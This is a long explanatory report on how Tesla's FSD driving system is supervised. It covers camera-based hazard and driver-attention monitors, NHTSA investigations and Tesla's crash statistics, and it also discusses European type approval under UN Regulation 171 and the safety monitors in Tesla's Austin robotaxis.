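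In thick fog the driver may not be able to see the lorry either. The car then has to slow down before anything appears, until it can stop within the visible distance, D. This is the stopping condition from the red-light example, with D in place of the distance to the line. If the driver can see 50 metres, the highest safe speed is about 42 mph. A monitor that enforced this condition would be a supervisory layer in the full runtime-assurance sense, because it would limit the speed the network could choose without needing to identify an obstacle. It would need a reliable estimate of D. The detection distances that NHTSA requested for clear air, fog, smoke and glare would show how much D shrinks when visibility is poor.

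Tesla may prefer to teach the driving network to slow down. When it announced version 15, it promised more natural speed control in bad weather, according to *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍* (纯电星球News, 2026). That could help a great deal, but the network would still need to detect fog before it could slow down for it.

### Why the monitor can share the network's blindness

FSD relies only on cameras to detect what is on the road, according to NHTSA. Without another sensor, the monitor has to assess the cameras from the images they produce.

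Software can recognise glare from low sun and dirt on a lens without knowing what is hidden behind them. Glare leaves a patch of pixels at their maximum value, and dirt stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves. Thin fog or dust is harder to recognise because it lowers the contrast gradually. A pale lorry in haze can look much like an empty road under a grey sky, so the driving network can miss the lorry without the monitor detecting a problem with the view.

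Suppose that in haze the network misses a vehicle ahead once in 1,000 encounters, and that the monitor fails to detect the haze in one hazy scene in ten. If these errors were independent, they would happen together once in 10,000 encounters. But if the network misses vehicles mostly in the scenes where the monitor fails to detect the haze, they would happen together almost once in 1,000 encounters, and the monitor would provide hardly any protection.

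The crashes in which FSD missed a vehicle ahead and the monitor gave no timely alert fit this explanation. They don't prove it, because even if the monitor usually worked, most recorded crashes would be crashes in which both FSD and the monitor failed.

A radar could expose some of these errors. If it picked up an echo from 60 metres ahead while the cameras showed an empty road, the mismatch would be a reason to doubt the cameras.

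Musk's reply is that ordinary radar makes the car less safe. In private messages that Lambert, the editor of Electrek, later published, Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" but said that no such radar existed. With ordinary radar, he wrote, the extra noise outweighed the benefit. Lambert pointed him to high-resolution radars that were already available, and Musk didn't respond to that part. (Electrek later summarised the exchange as an admission that adding radar is safer, which leaves out Musk's distinction between the two kinds.)

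His objection is stronger against using radar to drive than against using it to monitor the cameras. A car that brakes for false echoes may cause a crash. But Tesla could use radar only to check the cameras, and a false echo would then cause an unnecessary alert but no braking. Too many unnecessary alerts would again teach drivers to ignore them, so the radar would still have to be fairly accurate.

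### Tesla's answer on photon counting

On Tesla's earnings call in April 2025, Wells Fargo analyst Colin Langan asked how a camera-only car would cope with sun glare, fog and dust. Musk replied that glare "does not blind the camera" and credited a method he called "direct photon count", according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*.

A digital camera normally sends its sensor's readings through an image signal processor, which turns them into a picture that looks good to people. The processor may turn several levels of very bright light into the same white. Musk said that Tesla bypasses this processor and gives the network the sensor's readings. He said the car can then drive "pretty much straight at the sun" and see in what looks like total darkness. He thought it could see slightly better than the average person in fog, but he did not address dust.

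The principle is sound, because processing can discard information about the road but can't add any. The method can therefore recover detail that the processor would have discarded, and it should help most when the sun is low. It can't recover detail that the sensor never recorded, for example because a pixel had already reached its maximum value or dirt covered the lens.

Fog is a harder case, because it scatters the light before it reaches the camera. An object's contrast against its background falls off exponentially with distance:

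C = C₀e^(−βd)

C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance, and β depends on how thick the fog is. Suppose a network needs at least 5% of the original contrast to detect a lorry, which limits it to 100 metres in a particular fog. If better data let it work with half that contrast, it would detect the lorry at 123 metres. At 60 mph, a car covers the extra 23 metres in less than a second.

Musk gave no test results on the call. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for them, along with the hardware and software versions in which "Direct Photon Count Capability" is active. It also asked whether the feature would have improved detection in each of the crashes. Tesla has announced the feature, but the number of cars that have it and its performance in fog or dust are not public.

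Photon counting also improves the cameras' data and is not a monitor. It could complicate monitoring. If Tesla had trained the monitor on processed images, the monitor might raise alerts about glare that the driving network could now handle, which would give Tesla a reason to make the monitor less sensitive. NHTSA asked whether Tesla had changed the monitor's thresholds because of photon counting.

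### "Vision Failsafe Ranker" and "Radar Saves Us"

"Vision Failsafe Ranker" is the closest thing to a public name for part of the monitor. In the July letter, NHTSA lists it with a "Legacy Vision Failsafe", presumably its predecessor, and asks which of the crashed cars had the Ranker installed. It also requests, for both, the size of the training data, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and ten random examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe.

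These questions are good evidence that Tesla trained both components on labelled examples, and that each one sorts scenes into those that trigger a failsafe and those that don't. In that case the monitor is a learned model, and Tesla can't verify it as thoroughly as a few lines of code that compare a speed with a limit. The Ranker may be the update that Tesla began in June 2024, but NHTSA doesn't say so. In machine learning, a ranker usually orders items by score, so my guess from the name is that this one might order scenes by how badly the view has deteriorated. NHTSA also doesn't say in the letter whether the Ranker is separate from the driving network, or whether its trigger does anything more than alert the driver.

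Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us" during the earlier phase of the investigation. The agency considers it "particularly relevant" to design changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. NHTSA has asked for the supporting tests and reports, and for internal messages about why Tesla produced the document. According to Electrek, the title had never appeared in public before. NHTSA prints it in square brackets, which it tells companies to use to mark confidential information, so Tesla may have wanted to keep even the title secret.

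The document's text, author and date are not public. NHTSA's description indicates that it bears on the limits of a camera-only system, but reveals little about its conclusions. Electrek argues that it "almost certainly" contains an analysis by Tesla showing that radar catches things cameras miss. If so, it could help NHTSA show that Tesla knew about the weakness when it removed the radar, or learned of it later and left the cars as they were. But the document could be a careful study or one engineer's argument that colleagues later refuted.

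Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. No public reply is known. Electrek reports that NHTSA usually completes an Engineering Analysis within 18 months, which would mean by about September 2027.

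## How does the car check that its driver is watching the road?

FSD checks its driver mainly with a camera above the rear-view mirror. When the camera can't see the driver well enough, the car prompts them to apply a little force to the steering wheel instead. If the driver ignores repeated warnings, the software switches FSD off for the rest of the trip and can bring the car to a stop. The monitor checks only the driver's attention, so it does nothing when an attentive driver misses the network's mistake.

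### From a glance away to a stopped car

According to Tesla's owner's manual for the Model S, a green indicator on the screen shows that the cabin camera is monitoring the driver. The driver can't turn this monitoring off. If the driver repeatedly looks away from the road, a message appears, and it disappears once the driver looks back. A handheld device in view of the camera also triggers a reminder to pay attention.

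If the camera has no clear view of the driver's hands and arms, the screen periodically shows a request to turn the wheel slightly. The car detects the response as torque, or turning force, on the steering wheel.

A driver who keeps ignoring either kind of prompt gets a series of stronger warnings, and then a "strikeout", which disables FSD for the rest of the drive. The driver is then supposed to take the wheel. If they don't, the Model S sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. In the Model 3 edition, Tesla says the car "safely pulls over" instead. The difference matters on a motorway, where a car stopped in its lane can cause a crash. Tesla doesn't explain whether the difference depends on the model, the country or the age of the text.

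Something must also steer the car while it slows down. Tesla doesn't say in the manual whether the driving network does this, but if it does, the fallback for that network depends partly on the network itself.

Five strikeouts bring a week's suspension from FSD. Strikeouts are counted per car, so anyone who drives it can add to the total. Tesla removes a strikeout after 3.5 days without another, down from seven days in 2024, according to Notebookcheck. A driver with one strikeout every four days, or about 91 a year, would therefore never be suspended. Under the old rule, the same would have been true of a driver with one every eight days, or about 46 a year. The penalty thus deters bursts of inattention more than a steady habit. Taking over from FSD voluntarily doesn't count against the driver, which is sensible because a penalty might make drivers hesitate to intervene.

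### Fixed numbers and learned judgements

Tesla publishes exact numbers only for the penalties. The earlier stages depend on undisclosed sensor thresholds and on software that interprets images of the driver.

| What the car checks | Likely method | What Tesla has published |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belt, doors, driver in the seat | Simple sensors | FSD switches off if the belt opens, a door opens or the driver leaves the seat |
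| Force on the wheel | A sensor reading compared with a threshold | That the force should be "slight" |
| Eyes, hands and phones | A learned classifier | What it looks for, but no time limits or error rates |
| Strikeouts | A counter | Five bring a week's suspension |

The car probably monitors its driver with a learned classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, which here are likely images of attentive and inattentive drivers. Tesla hasn't described the model, but recognising a phone or the direction of someone's gaze would be hard with ordinary code. In its December 2025 letter about traffic violations, NHTSA asked for the system's "classification of driver attention status" before each crash, which also suggests a classifier.

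Such a model can mistake an attentive driver for a distracted one, or the reverse. Even a perfect reading of the driver's gaze wouldn't show whether the driver was thinking about the road.

The thresholds may also change with the situation. NHTSA asked whether Tesla adjusts them and the timing of alerts to suit the driving environment and the system's limitations. Tesla had already promised such adjustments for Autopilot in a December 2023 recall.

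### The 2023 recall and its review

The recall followed a long investigation of crashes under Autopilot. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use (75 turned out to involve FSD Beta). In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, an object or a person in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal.

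For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

In the earlier example of a stationary lorry, a driver at 60 mph needed about 3.2 seconds to react and stop. An attentive driver could therefore probably have avoided most of the 59 crashes in the first two rows. In July 2023, for instance, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

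The agency also had data on how drivers responded in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

The most damaging finding is that these drivers had met Tesla's criteria for attention at the time, even though they weren't supervising the car. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a "weak driver engagement system" with permissive automation, leaving a "critical safety gap".

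NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five parts of Tesla's remedy. Tesla made the monitoring stricter for the period just after a driver switches Autopilot on, and for driving near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways. It introduced the one-week suspension. It enlarged the warnings on the Model 3 and Model Y and moved them closer to the driver's line of sight. It added an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, to reduce confusion about which functions were on. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, had received the remedy by January 2026.

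NHTSA soon doubted that this was enough. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) records that the agency opened a review on 25 April 2024 after finding 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. Nine were frontal collisions of the kind the recall should have reduced. We can't tell from 20 crashes whether the rate had fallen, but NHTSA's test centre also found that when the cabin camera had no clear view, there was no difference in when warnings began between cars with and without the remedy. Drivers could also reverse the single-pull setting, even while driving.

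The review still appears to be open. NHTSA excluded FSD from its information request, so the results would apply to FSD only where it shares its monitoring with the product under review.

### From the wheel to the camera

Torque was a poor measure of attention from the start, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere. Cristovao notes in *Tesla adds Driver Monitoring System, DMS to Model 3 and Model Y* that the car also sometimes prompted attentive drivers whose hands were already on the wheel. He says the checks were about 30 to 60 seconds apart, in which time a car at 65 mph travels 870 to 1,740 metres. In 2023 a researcher found a setting that suppresses the prompts, and NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer questions about it under oath.

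Tesla made the cabin camera the main check in 2024. Under version 12.4.2, the monitor "primarily relies on the cabin camera", according to the release notes in Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2*. Notebookcheck reports that cars went back to checking for torque on the steering wheel when the driver wore sunglasses or a low-brimmed hat, or when the cabin was too dark. Tesla added support for sunglasses in version 12.5.4 that September, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD attention monitoring system also checks for handheld devices*.

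Tesla also replaced the older manual's instruction to keep hands on the wheel with one to "remain attentive" and be ready to take over. Gaze is a better guide to attention than steering-wheel torque, so the new monitor should catch some distracted drivers whom the old one missed. But drivers with their hands in their laps take longer to correct the steering.

A 2026 update reportedly improved eye tracking, particularly in low light and behind glasses, and aimed to reduce unnecessary wheel prompts. The source is a blog post by the vendor Basenor, *Tesla Admits Driver Monitoring Change Was Never Documented*, which also accuses Tesla of changing the monitoring without telling owners. If the accusation is right, drivers may not know how much inattention the car currently allows.

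### Texting "depending on context"

On 4 December 2025, an X user asked Musk whether FSD version 14.2.1 allowed texting at the wheel. "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," he replied. He had promised the change at a shareholder meeting a month earlier, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk claims Tesla FSD drivers can now text and drive*.

The software did seem to have become more tolerant. In Longport's *We tested Tesla Full Self-Driving’s ability to let you text and drive*, the writer used a phone at different levels of congestion. In lighter traffic the car gave no alerts, but in heavy congestion it alerted the driver to watch the road. The test was informal, and Tesla gave no technical details of what determines the alerts. A programmer could have written a rule based on the number of nearby cars, or Tesla could have trained the monitor to take account of the whole scene.

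Light traffic has fewer cars to hit, but it usually moves faster. At 70 mph, a driver who looks at a phone for five seconds travels 156 metres without seeing the road. If FSD runs a red light, a single crossing car is enough for a serious crash.

Nearly all US states ban texting while driving, and about half ban any use of a handheld phone, EVMagz reports. Safety experts told Fortune (2025) that what Musk suggested in his answer was illegal. Police in Illinois, Arizona and New York also disagreed with him in their responses, according to Supercar Blondie's *Elon Musk said Tesla FSD will let drivers use their phones*. NHTSA had sent its questions about adaptive monitoring thresholds the day before his post. In August 2026, Tesla still instructed drivers in its Model 3 manual not to use handheld devices.

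### Drowsy drivers

Tesla's cars can also look for signs of drowsiness when a person is driving. With update 2025.32.3, some cars reportedly responded with the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", and another message suggested FSD to drivers who were drifting out of their lane. A press release from Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, carried by Capitol Releases, attributes both messages to reporting by WIRED.

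The car prompts drivers to turn on FSD when it detects that they are drowsy, but FSD needs an alert supervisor. In a message to Tesla, NHTSA objected that these prompts could encourage people to rely too heavily on FSD and suggest that it works without continuous monitoring. The agency also asked how Tesla reconciled them with its position that drivers must stay attentive at all times. A prompt to pull over and rest would avoid this problem, though a driver who is falling asleep and won't stop may be safer with FSD on than off.

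NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. In September of that year, Representative Krishnamoorthi then asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards when the camera's view is poor, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Popa's *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026) reports that he wanted an answer by 30 September and also mentions 13 citations issued to drivers in California.

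Some of the videos may be staged, and 43 clips are not evidence of how common sleeping is among millions of drivers. But if even a few are genuine, the monitor failed in those cases for long enough that someone could film the sleeping driver.

### Can an attentive driver catch the mistake?

The monitor can switch FSD off, and it has its own sensor, pointed at the driver. But it responds only to the driver's behaviour, not to the driving network's. If FSD starts to turn into oncoming traffic while the driver is looking straight ahead, nothing triggers the monitor, so protection depends on the driver noticing the error and correcting it in time.

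For each crash in its traffic-violation investigation, NHTSA asked Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately, including when FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do. It also requested crash timelines that include the driver's attention status, hands on the wheel, steering and braking. These records could separate crashes in which the monitor missed a distracted driver from those in which an attentive driver had no time to intervene.

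The Autopilot crashes are an imperfect guide here. The hazard was usually something outside the car, such as a truck across the road, which an attentive driver could see well in advance. An error by an end-to-end network may become visible only when the car starts to move the wrong way. Suppose FSD suddenly steers towards the next lane with a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. Before a driver with reaction time r responds, the car moves sideways by

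s = ½ × 2 × r²

If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car moves 2.25 metres sideways in that time. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has only 0.9 metres on each side, so it would be well over the line. If a driver with both hands on the wheel could respond in half a second, the car would move only 25 centimetres. Watching the road may therefore not be enough to correct sudden steering errors in time, and the move away from hands on the wheel could do the most harm in these cases.

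A better network can also make the driver supervise less carefully. One owner who sleeps while FSD drives told NBC News, "As it’s gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." This can cancel most of the improvement. As an invented example, suppose the network makes one dangerous error every 100 miles and the driver misses 1 in 100 of them, so one error gets through every 10,000 miles. If Tesla makes errors 25 times rarer, but the driver relaxes and misses one in five, one gets through every 12,500 miles, which is only slightly better.

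There is little public evidence on how well drivers pay attention while using FSD. The National Transportation Safety Board said in April 2026 that hands-free driving systems do not improve safety, according to a Claims Journal headline. This supports the worry about driver attention, but it doesn't measure how quickly FSD drivers respond to errors. NHTSA's detailed crash data predate version 12 and the camera-based monitor.

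The design of the controls may also affect how well drivers pay attention. NHTSA found that Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched its steering off when the driver adjusted the wheel. Rival systems let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed steering, which makes it easier for the driver to stay involved. Steering by hand also switches FSD off, so its drivers mostly have to choose between watching and taking over completely.

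The people who need FSD most may be the least able to supervise it, as Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*. Musk says FSD "enables safer mobility" for older people, and Tesla has featured a 93-year-old driver in an advertisement.

### Tesla's crash figures

Tesla's answer to such worries is that cars using FSD crash less often. If drivers were failing as supervisors, the argument goes, the crash figures would show it. Its chief financial officer reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Musk has shown a chart claiming "85% less crashes". (An 85% reduction would make the car about 6.7 times safer, not 10, though the two claims may rest on different methods.)

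Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims in June 2026. Their letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) relies largely on a Reuters investigation and makes four objections.

The most serious problem is that Tesla counted only crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed away, which include many milder crashes. According to NHTSA's Autopilot analysis, airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police, so an average fleet would look about 5.6 times (1/0.18) safer than average if someone compared its airbag crashes with everyone else's police-reported ones. Tow-away crashes are a narrower group than police-reported crashes, so the distortion in Tesla's figure should be smaller, but it still favours Tesla.

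Tesla also compared its cars with the average vehicle on American roads, which is much older and often lacks modern safety features. A fairer test would compare the same Teslas on the same kinds of road, with and without FSD.

The senators also object that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if FSD was on within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30. If a driver took over after a bad manoeuvre and crashed six seconds later, Tesla would not attribute the crash to FSD. The shorter window may matter less than this suggests. NHTSA studied 55 Autopilot crashes in which drivers had apparently switched off the steering by accident, and 43 of them happened within five seconds of the switch-off. However, drivers who knowingly take over from FSD may go longer before crashing.

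Finally, Tesla may not learn of a crash if the car has no mobile signal or the impact destroys its antenna. NHTSA independently found Autopilot crashes that the cars had never reported to Tesla over its data link.

Former Tesla workers who labelled driving videos told Reuters about near misses with children, which crash counts would not include. The Miami Herald reported that Tesla did not respond to requests for comment on the senators' letter and that NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter.

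Like a count of red lights run, even flawless figures would measure the network and its driver together, so they wouldn't show how well either performs alone. Tesla could help separate the two by publishing how often drivers intervene to prevent a crash, how long they take to do so, and whether the monitor had classed them as attentive.

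## What limits do European rules place on the system?

European rules would put several fixed limits around FSD's driving network, including one that blocks manoeuvres when the driver isn't paying attention. Tesla asked for exemptions from some of the most important limits. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026. In November, Tesla tightened its European speed setting and began requiring hands on the wheel at high speed. These changes are the best public evidence that Tesla can restrict FSD in one region without retraining the network.

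The approval papers exist because carmakers in the European Union need a regulator's approval before they sell a driving system. In the United States they certify their own cars, and the regulator checks afterwards.

### UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings if the driver is not, and stop if the driver never responds. The manufacturer must also declare the system's boundaries, meaning the limits of the conditions in which it can work, and the system must alert the driver when it detects that it has reached one.

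FSD does not fit all of this. In its *Article 39* dashboard, Tesla makes five requests for exemption, which show where the conflicts lie:

| Subject | What Tesla asked FSD to be allowed to do |
|---|---|
| Hands, on highways | Start manoeuvres itself without asking for hands on the wheel, if the car can monitor the driver visually |
| Hands, on other roads | The same |
| Inattentive drivers | Start manoeuvres whatever state the driver monitor detects, even after a warning |
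| Cornering | Exceed the limit on sideways acceleration |
| Speed | In certain cases, raise its maximum speed above the detected limit to suit the traffic |

The request about inattentive drivers matters most for supervision. Under the regulation, the driver monitor can stop the car from starting a lane change. That gives it a veto over one kind of action, which is more than the American monitor is known to have. Tesla argues that the veto is unnecessary because drivers are attentive. Across 513 million lane changes under FSD in North America, only 2.5% followed a driver-monitoring warning within seven seconds, and 0.6% followed a request to look at the road. But 2.5% of 513 million is about 12.8 million lane changes, many of which such a veto might have blocked or delayed. (Blocking a lane change has risks of its own, for example when the lane is about to end.)

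The cornering limit would be easy to enforce with a few lines of code. Tesla's figures imply that it is 3 metres per second squared. A car at speed v on a bend of radius r has a sideways acceleration of v²/r, so it must satisfy

v² / r ≤ 3

On a bend with a radius of 25 metres, this allows about 31 km/h. Tesla reports that FSD reaches this acceleration 55–75% less often than people driving Teslas with active safety features. FSD does still reach it, so if Tesla has set a fixed cap on cornering, the cap is probably higher.

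Tesla also argues more generally that its network is incompatible with deterministic rules because it plans by "continuous probabilistic optimization". This is unconvincing technically, since a cap on a network's output works however the network produced that output. Tesla's better argument is that such caps would prevent some safe and sensible manoeuvres.

### Approval by exception

Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858 lets a member state approve technology that doesn't fit existing rules. The maker has to show that its system is at least as safe as the rules would require. The approval is valid at first only in the country that grants it, though other member states can recognise it. The European Commission then puts an EU-wide approval to a vote of the member states.

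The Article 39 route changes what the approval papers can reveal. Tesla would have to show under Regulation 171 that a limit on cornering exists and works, but under Article 39 it can use crash statistics to argue that FSD is safe enough overall without that limit.

### Tesla's evidence

Tesla's dashboard presents eight studies. Some compare FSD with people driving Teslas that have active safety features, mostly in North America, while others test FSD in Europe.

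| Study | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Crash rates on each class of road, North America | 40–69% fewer major collisions and 48–59% fewer minor ones under FSD |
| Lane changes | Collision rates during lane changes | 99% fewer minor collisions on highways, 95% fewer elsewhere |
| Engineering fleet | More than 793,000 miles in eight European countries | No collisions that Tesla attributes to FSD's performance |
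| Fixed routes | More than 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities | More than 99% passed, with no safety-critical events |
| Speed | 708 European samples in which FSD exceeded the detected limit | At or below the median speed of nearby traffic in 98% of high-speed cases |

Tesla acknowledges that it can separate the fleet data by road class and period, but cannot directly separate all of it by traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. This is the main weakness of the fleet comparisons, because drivers may choose to use FSD when driving is easy.

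Suppose, for illustration, that FSD and human drivers are equally safe, with one crash per million miles in dry weather and three in rain. If 5% of FSD miles and 30% of manual miles were in rain, FSD would average 1.1 crashes per million miles and manual driving 1.6. FSD would then appear 31% safer even though it prevented no crashes. Differences in driving conditions could therefore explain a good part of a 40% gap in crash rates, but they would have to be much larger to explain a 69% gap.

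The European tests avoid some of these problems but have other limits. They recorded no collisions in 793,000 miles, which by the usual statistical rule of thumb puts the true rate below about one per 264,000 miles, with 95% confidence. That is a weak bound, and it describes FSD together with a driver who could take over. On the fixed routes, FSD passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77. Tesla doesn't count any of those failures as safety-critical. The fixed routes also give results by weather and time of day, which the fleet data can't.

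None of the eight studies isolates a supervisory layer.

### What RDW decided

RDW approved FSD on 10 April 2026. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) reports more than 400 individual compliance requirements. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but RDW requires them to watch the road and be able to take the wheel at once. Sensors check both, and repeated inattention leads to a temporary lockout, as in the United States.

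The approval does not seem to restrict FSD to easy roads. An RDW official told Reuters that drivers could use it in all road conditions, including narrow streets and routes that cyclists use (Alvarez, 2026, *Dutch regulator RDW notifies EU of plan to approve Tesla FSD (Supervised)*).

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing by RDW itself on test tracks and public roads, including in extreme weather. RDW also compared European test cars using FSD with the newest Teslas without it, though the people in the test cars may have been more careful than ordinary owners.

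RDW credits the system's safety largely to its "continuous and strict monitoring" of the driver. In April it wrote that this made FSD safer than other driver assistance systems. By June it had changed the claim to "at least as safe as" those systems, without giving a reason.

It did so after a dispute about Tesla's statistics. Tesla had given RDW its self-published safety figures, which independent researchers told Reuters were misleading marketing, according to *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (NL Times, 2026). *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, agreed there was room for doubt about Tesla's safety claim but said it had played no part in RDW's assessment. He refused to pause or reopen the approval. *Tesla leaned on Dutch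 regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails, which Reuters obtained later, in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000. The emails are not evidence that RDW gave way to this pressure.

RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD "without any relevant incidents". RDW doesn't define "relevant" in its explanation, and the distance is only about 600 kilometres per car. If ordinary drivers had one fatal crash every 200 million kilometres, they would average 0.12 fatal crashes over that total distance, so a clean record is weak evidence of how often the worst crashes happen. In late November RDW still had not needed to intervene over any relevant incident, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes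 relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

### The countries that followed, and their price

Lithuania was the first country to recognise the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia. Belgium and Denmark had joined them by 12 June, according to *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), a letter from the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group. Croatia, Latvia and Italy came later. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* counts twelve EU countries by early December, apparently including the Netherlands.

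EVMagz reports that Nordic officials questioned the product's name, its handling of speed limits and its performance on icy roads. ETSC objected that no public evidence supported RDW's safety claim, and that drivers could set the system to break the speed limit.

At the time, a European driver could let FSD exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Germany offered to support EU-wide approval if Tesla renamed the product and cut the maximum to 10%. Tesla did both, and RDW approved the changes in early November. The setting now returns to 0% each time the car starts, and other speed-related functions are off by default. *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that later that month RDW approved a requirement that drivers hold the wheel above 130 km/h. Tesla also made inattention warnings come earlier.

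On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the new setting lowers the highest permitted speed from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, its braking distance from that speed falls from 27 metres to 15. The hands-on rule will matter on few roads, because with a 10% margin FSD can exceed 130 km/h only where the limit is above about 118 km/h.

Member states may vote on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 countries that together have 65% of the EU's population. If the vote fails, the national approvals lapse after six months. According to a Commission letter reported by Jakobi, everyone involved considers further technical changes necessary before approval.

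### Settings or separate training?

The European and American products now differ in several ways that a driver would notice:

| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Speed above the limit | A driver setting of up to 10%, reset to 0% at each start | Speed profiles, most of them not tied to the posted limit |
| Hands on the wheel | Required above 130 km/h | Requested mainly when the cabin camera can't see the driver well |
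| Inattention warnings | Earlier since November | Timing unpublished, and reportedly more lenient in light traffic |
| Hardware | Tesla's newer computer (AI4) | Older computers too, with reduced software |

Tesla could produce such differences with settings outside the driving network or by training a separate network for Europe. The November changes look like settings. According to 凤凰网, RDW found that the speed and name changes would not adversely affect how the system works or drives, and left the original approval unamended. Tesla could deliver the changes in a software update. A retrained network might behave differently at any junction, so RDW would have had good reason to test the driving again. A rule requiring hands on the wheel above a fixed speed also needs only a comparison of the car's speed with that threshold, and it applies to the driver monitor, not the network.

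The evidence that the 10% is a hard cap on the car itself is weaker. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) describes it as a cap on how far the software can exceed the speed limit, while 凤凰网 describes a cap on what the driver can select. The two could differ, because Tesla had asked for FSD to be able to raise its own maximum speed to suit the traffic. If it still can, the car may exceed the maximum the driver selects. Tesla's request refers to a maximum speed, as do the American release notes for version 14, but the European papers don't establish whether that maximum caps the network's output or is one of its inputs.

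It is harder to tell whether the network itself is different. RDW says that European cars use different software versions and that the American version is "NOT comparable". That could mean that Tesla trained a separate network, put an older one in European cars, or kept the same one and changed the settings around it. But Tesla used North American crash rates to argue for approval in Europe, which makes sense only if the two versions drive in much the same way. RDW has not published a list of manoeuvres that differ, and says that commercially sensitive information limits what it can disclose.

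## What did the safety monitors in Austin's robotaxis do?

Tesla's safety monitors were employees who rode in its robotaxis and could stop them. For the first two months they sat in the front passenger seat, where they had no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla reported 19 crashes with a monitor aboard, but it has not published how many crashes the monitors prevented. It began removing the monitors in January 2026, and by August there seem to have been none left in its Austin robotaxis.

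### The launch

Tesla opened the service on 22 June 2025 with about a dozen Model Ys. Riders needed an invitation, and an employee rode along on every trip, according to ArenaEV's *Tesla Robotaxi arrives with a chaperone in the front seat*. Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* noted that most of the early riders seemed to be Tesla enthusiasts, judging by their social media profiles. Tesla planned to avoid bad weather and difficult junctions, and did not accept riders under 18, according to a Reuters report carried by teiss.

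Electrek (2025) reports that the cars ran an updated version of the FSD software used in customers' cars. The main change in supervision was moving the supervisor from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat. Electrek called this "purely for optics", because a supervisor in the driver's seat can do everything a supervisor in the passenger seat can, and has several other options.

### A stop button but no steering

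Monitors rode with a finger on a button that would stop the car, according to Electrek. Because they kept their hands near the door, observers assumed that Tesla had turned the Model Y's electronic door-open button into an emergency brake, Torque News reports.

In the first intervention that a rider filmed, the monitor pressed "Stop in Lane" on the central touchscreen when a UPS van was reversing into a parking space in front of the robotaxi, according to Teslarati. A touchscreen is slower to use than a button already under a finger. At 30 mph, the car travels another 13 metres if the monitor needs one extra second to find the right spot on the screen.

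After stopping, the robotaxi stayed still while the van kept reversing, and many observers thought a human driver would have backed out of the way. In May 2026, a construction truck did reverse into a robotaxi after stopping abruptly in front of it on a narrow street, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15400*, a copy of Tesla's crash report.

A monitor in the passenger seat could stop the car but couldn't steer, accelerate or reverse. If the network steered into an oncoming lane, the monitor could only stop the car there. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* describes how monitors had to get out, often in the middle of the road, and walk round to the driver's seat to drive the car.

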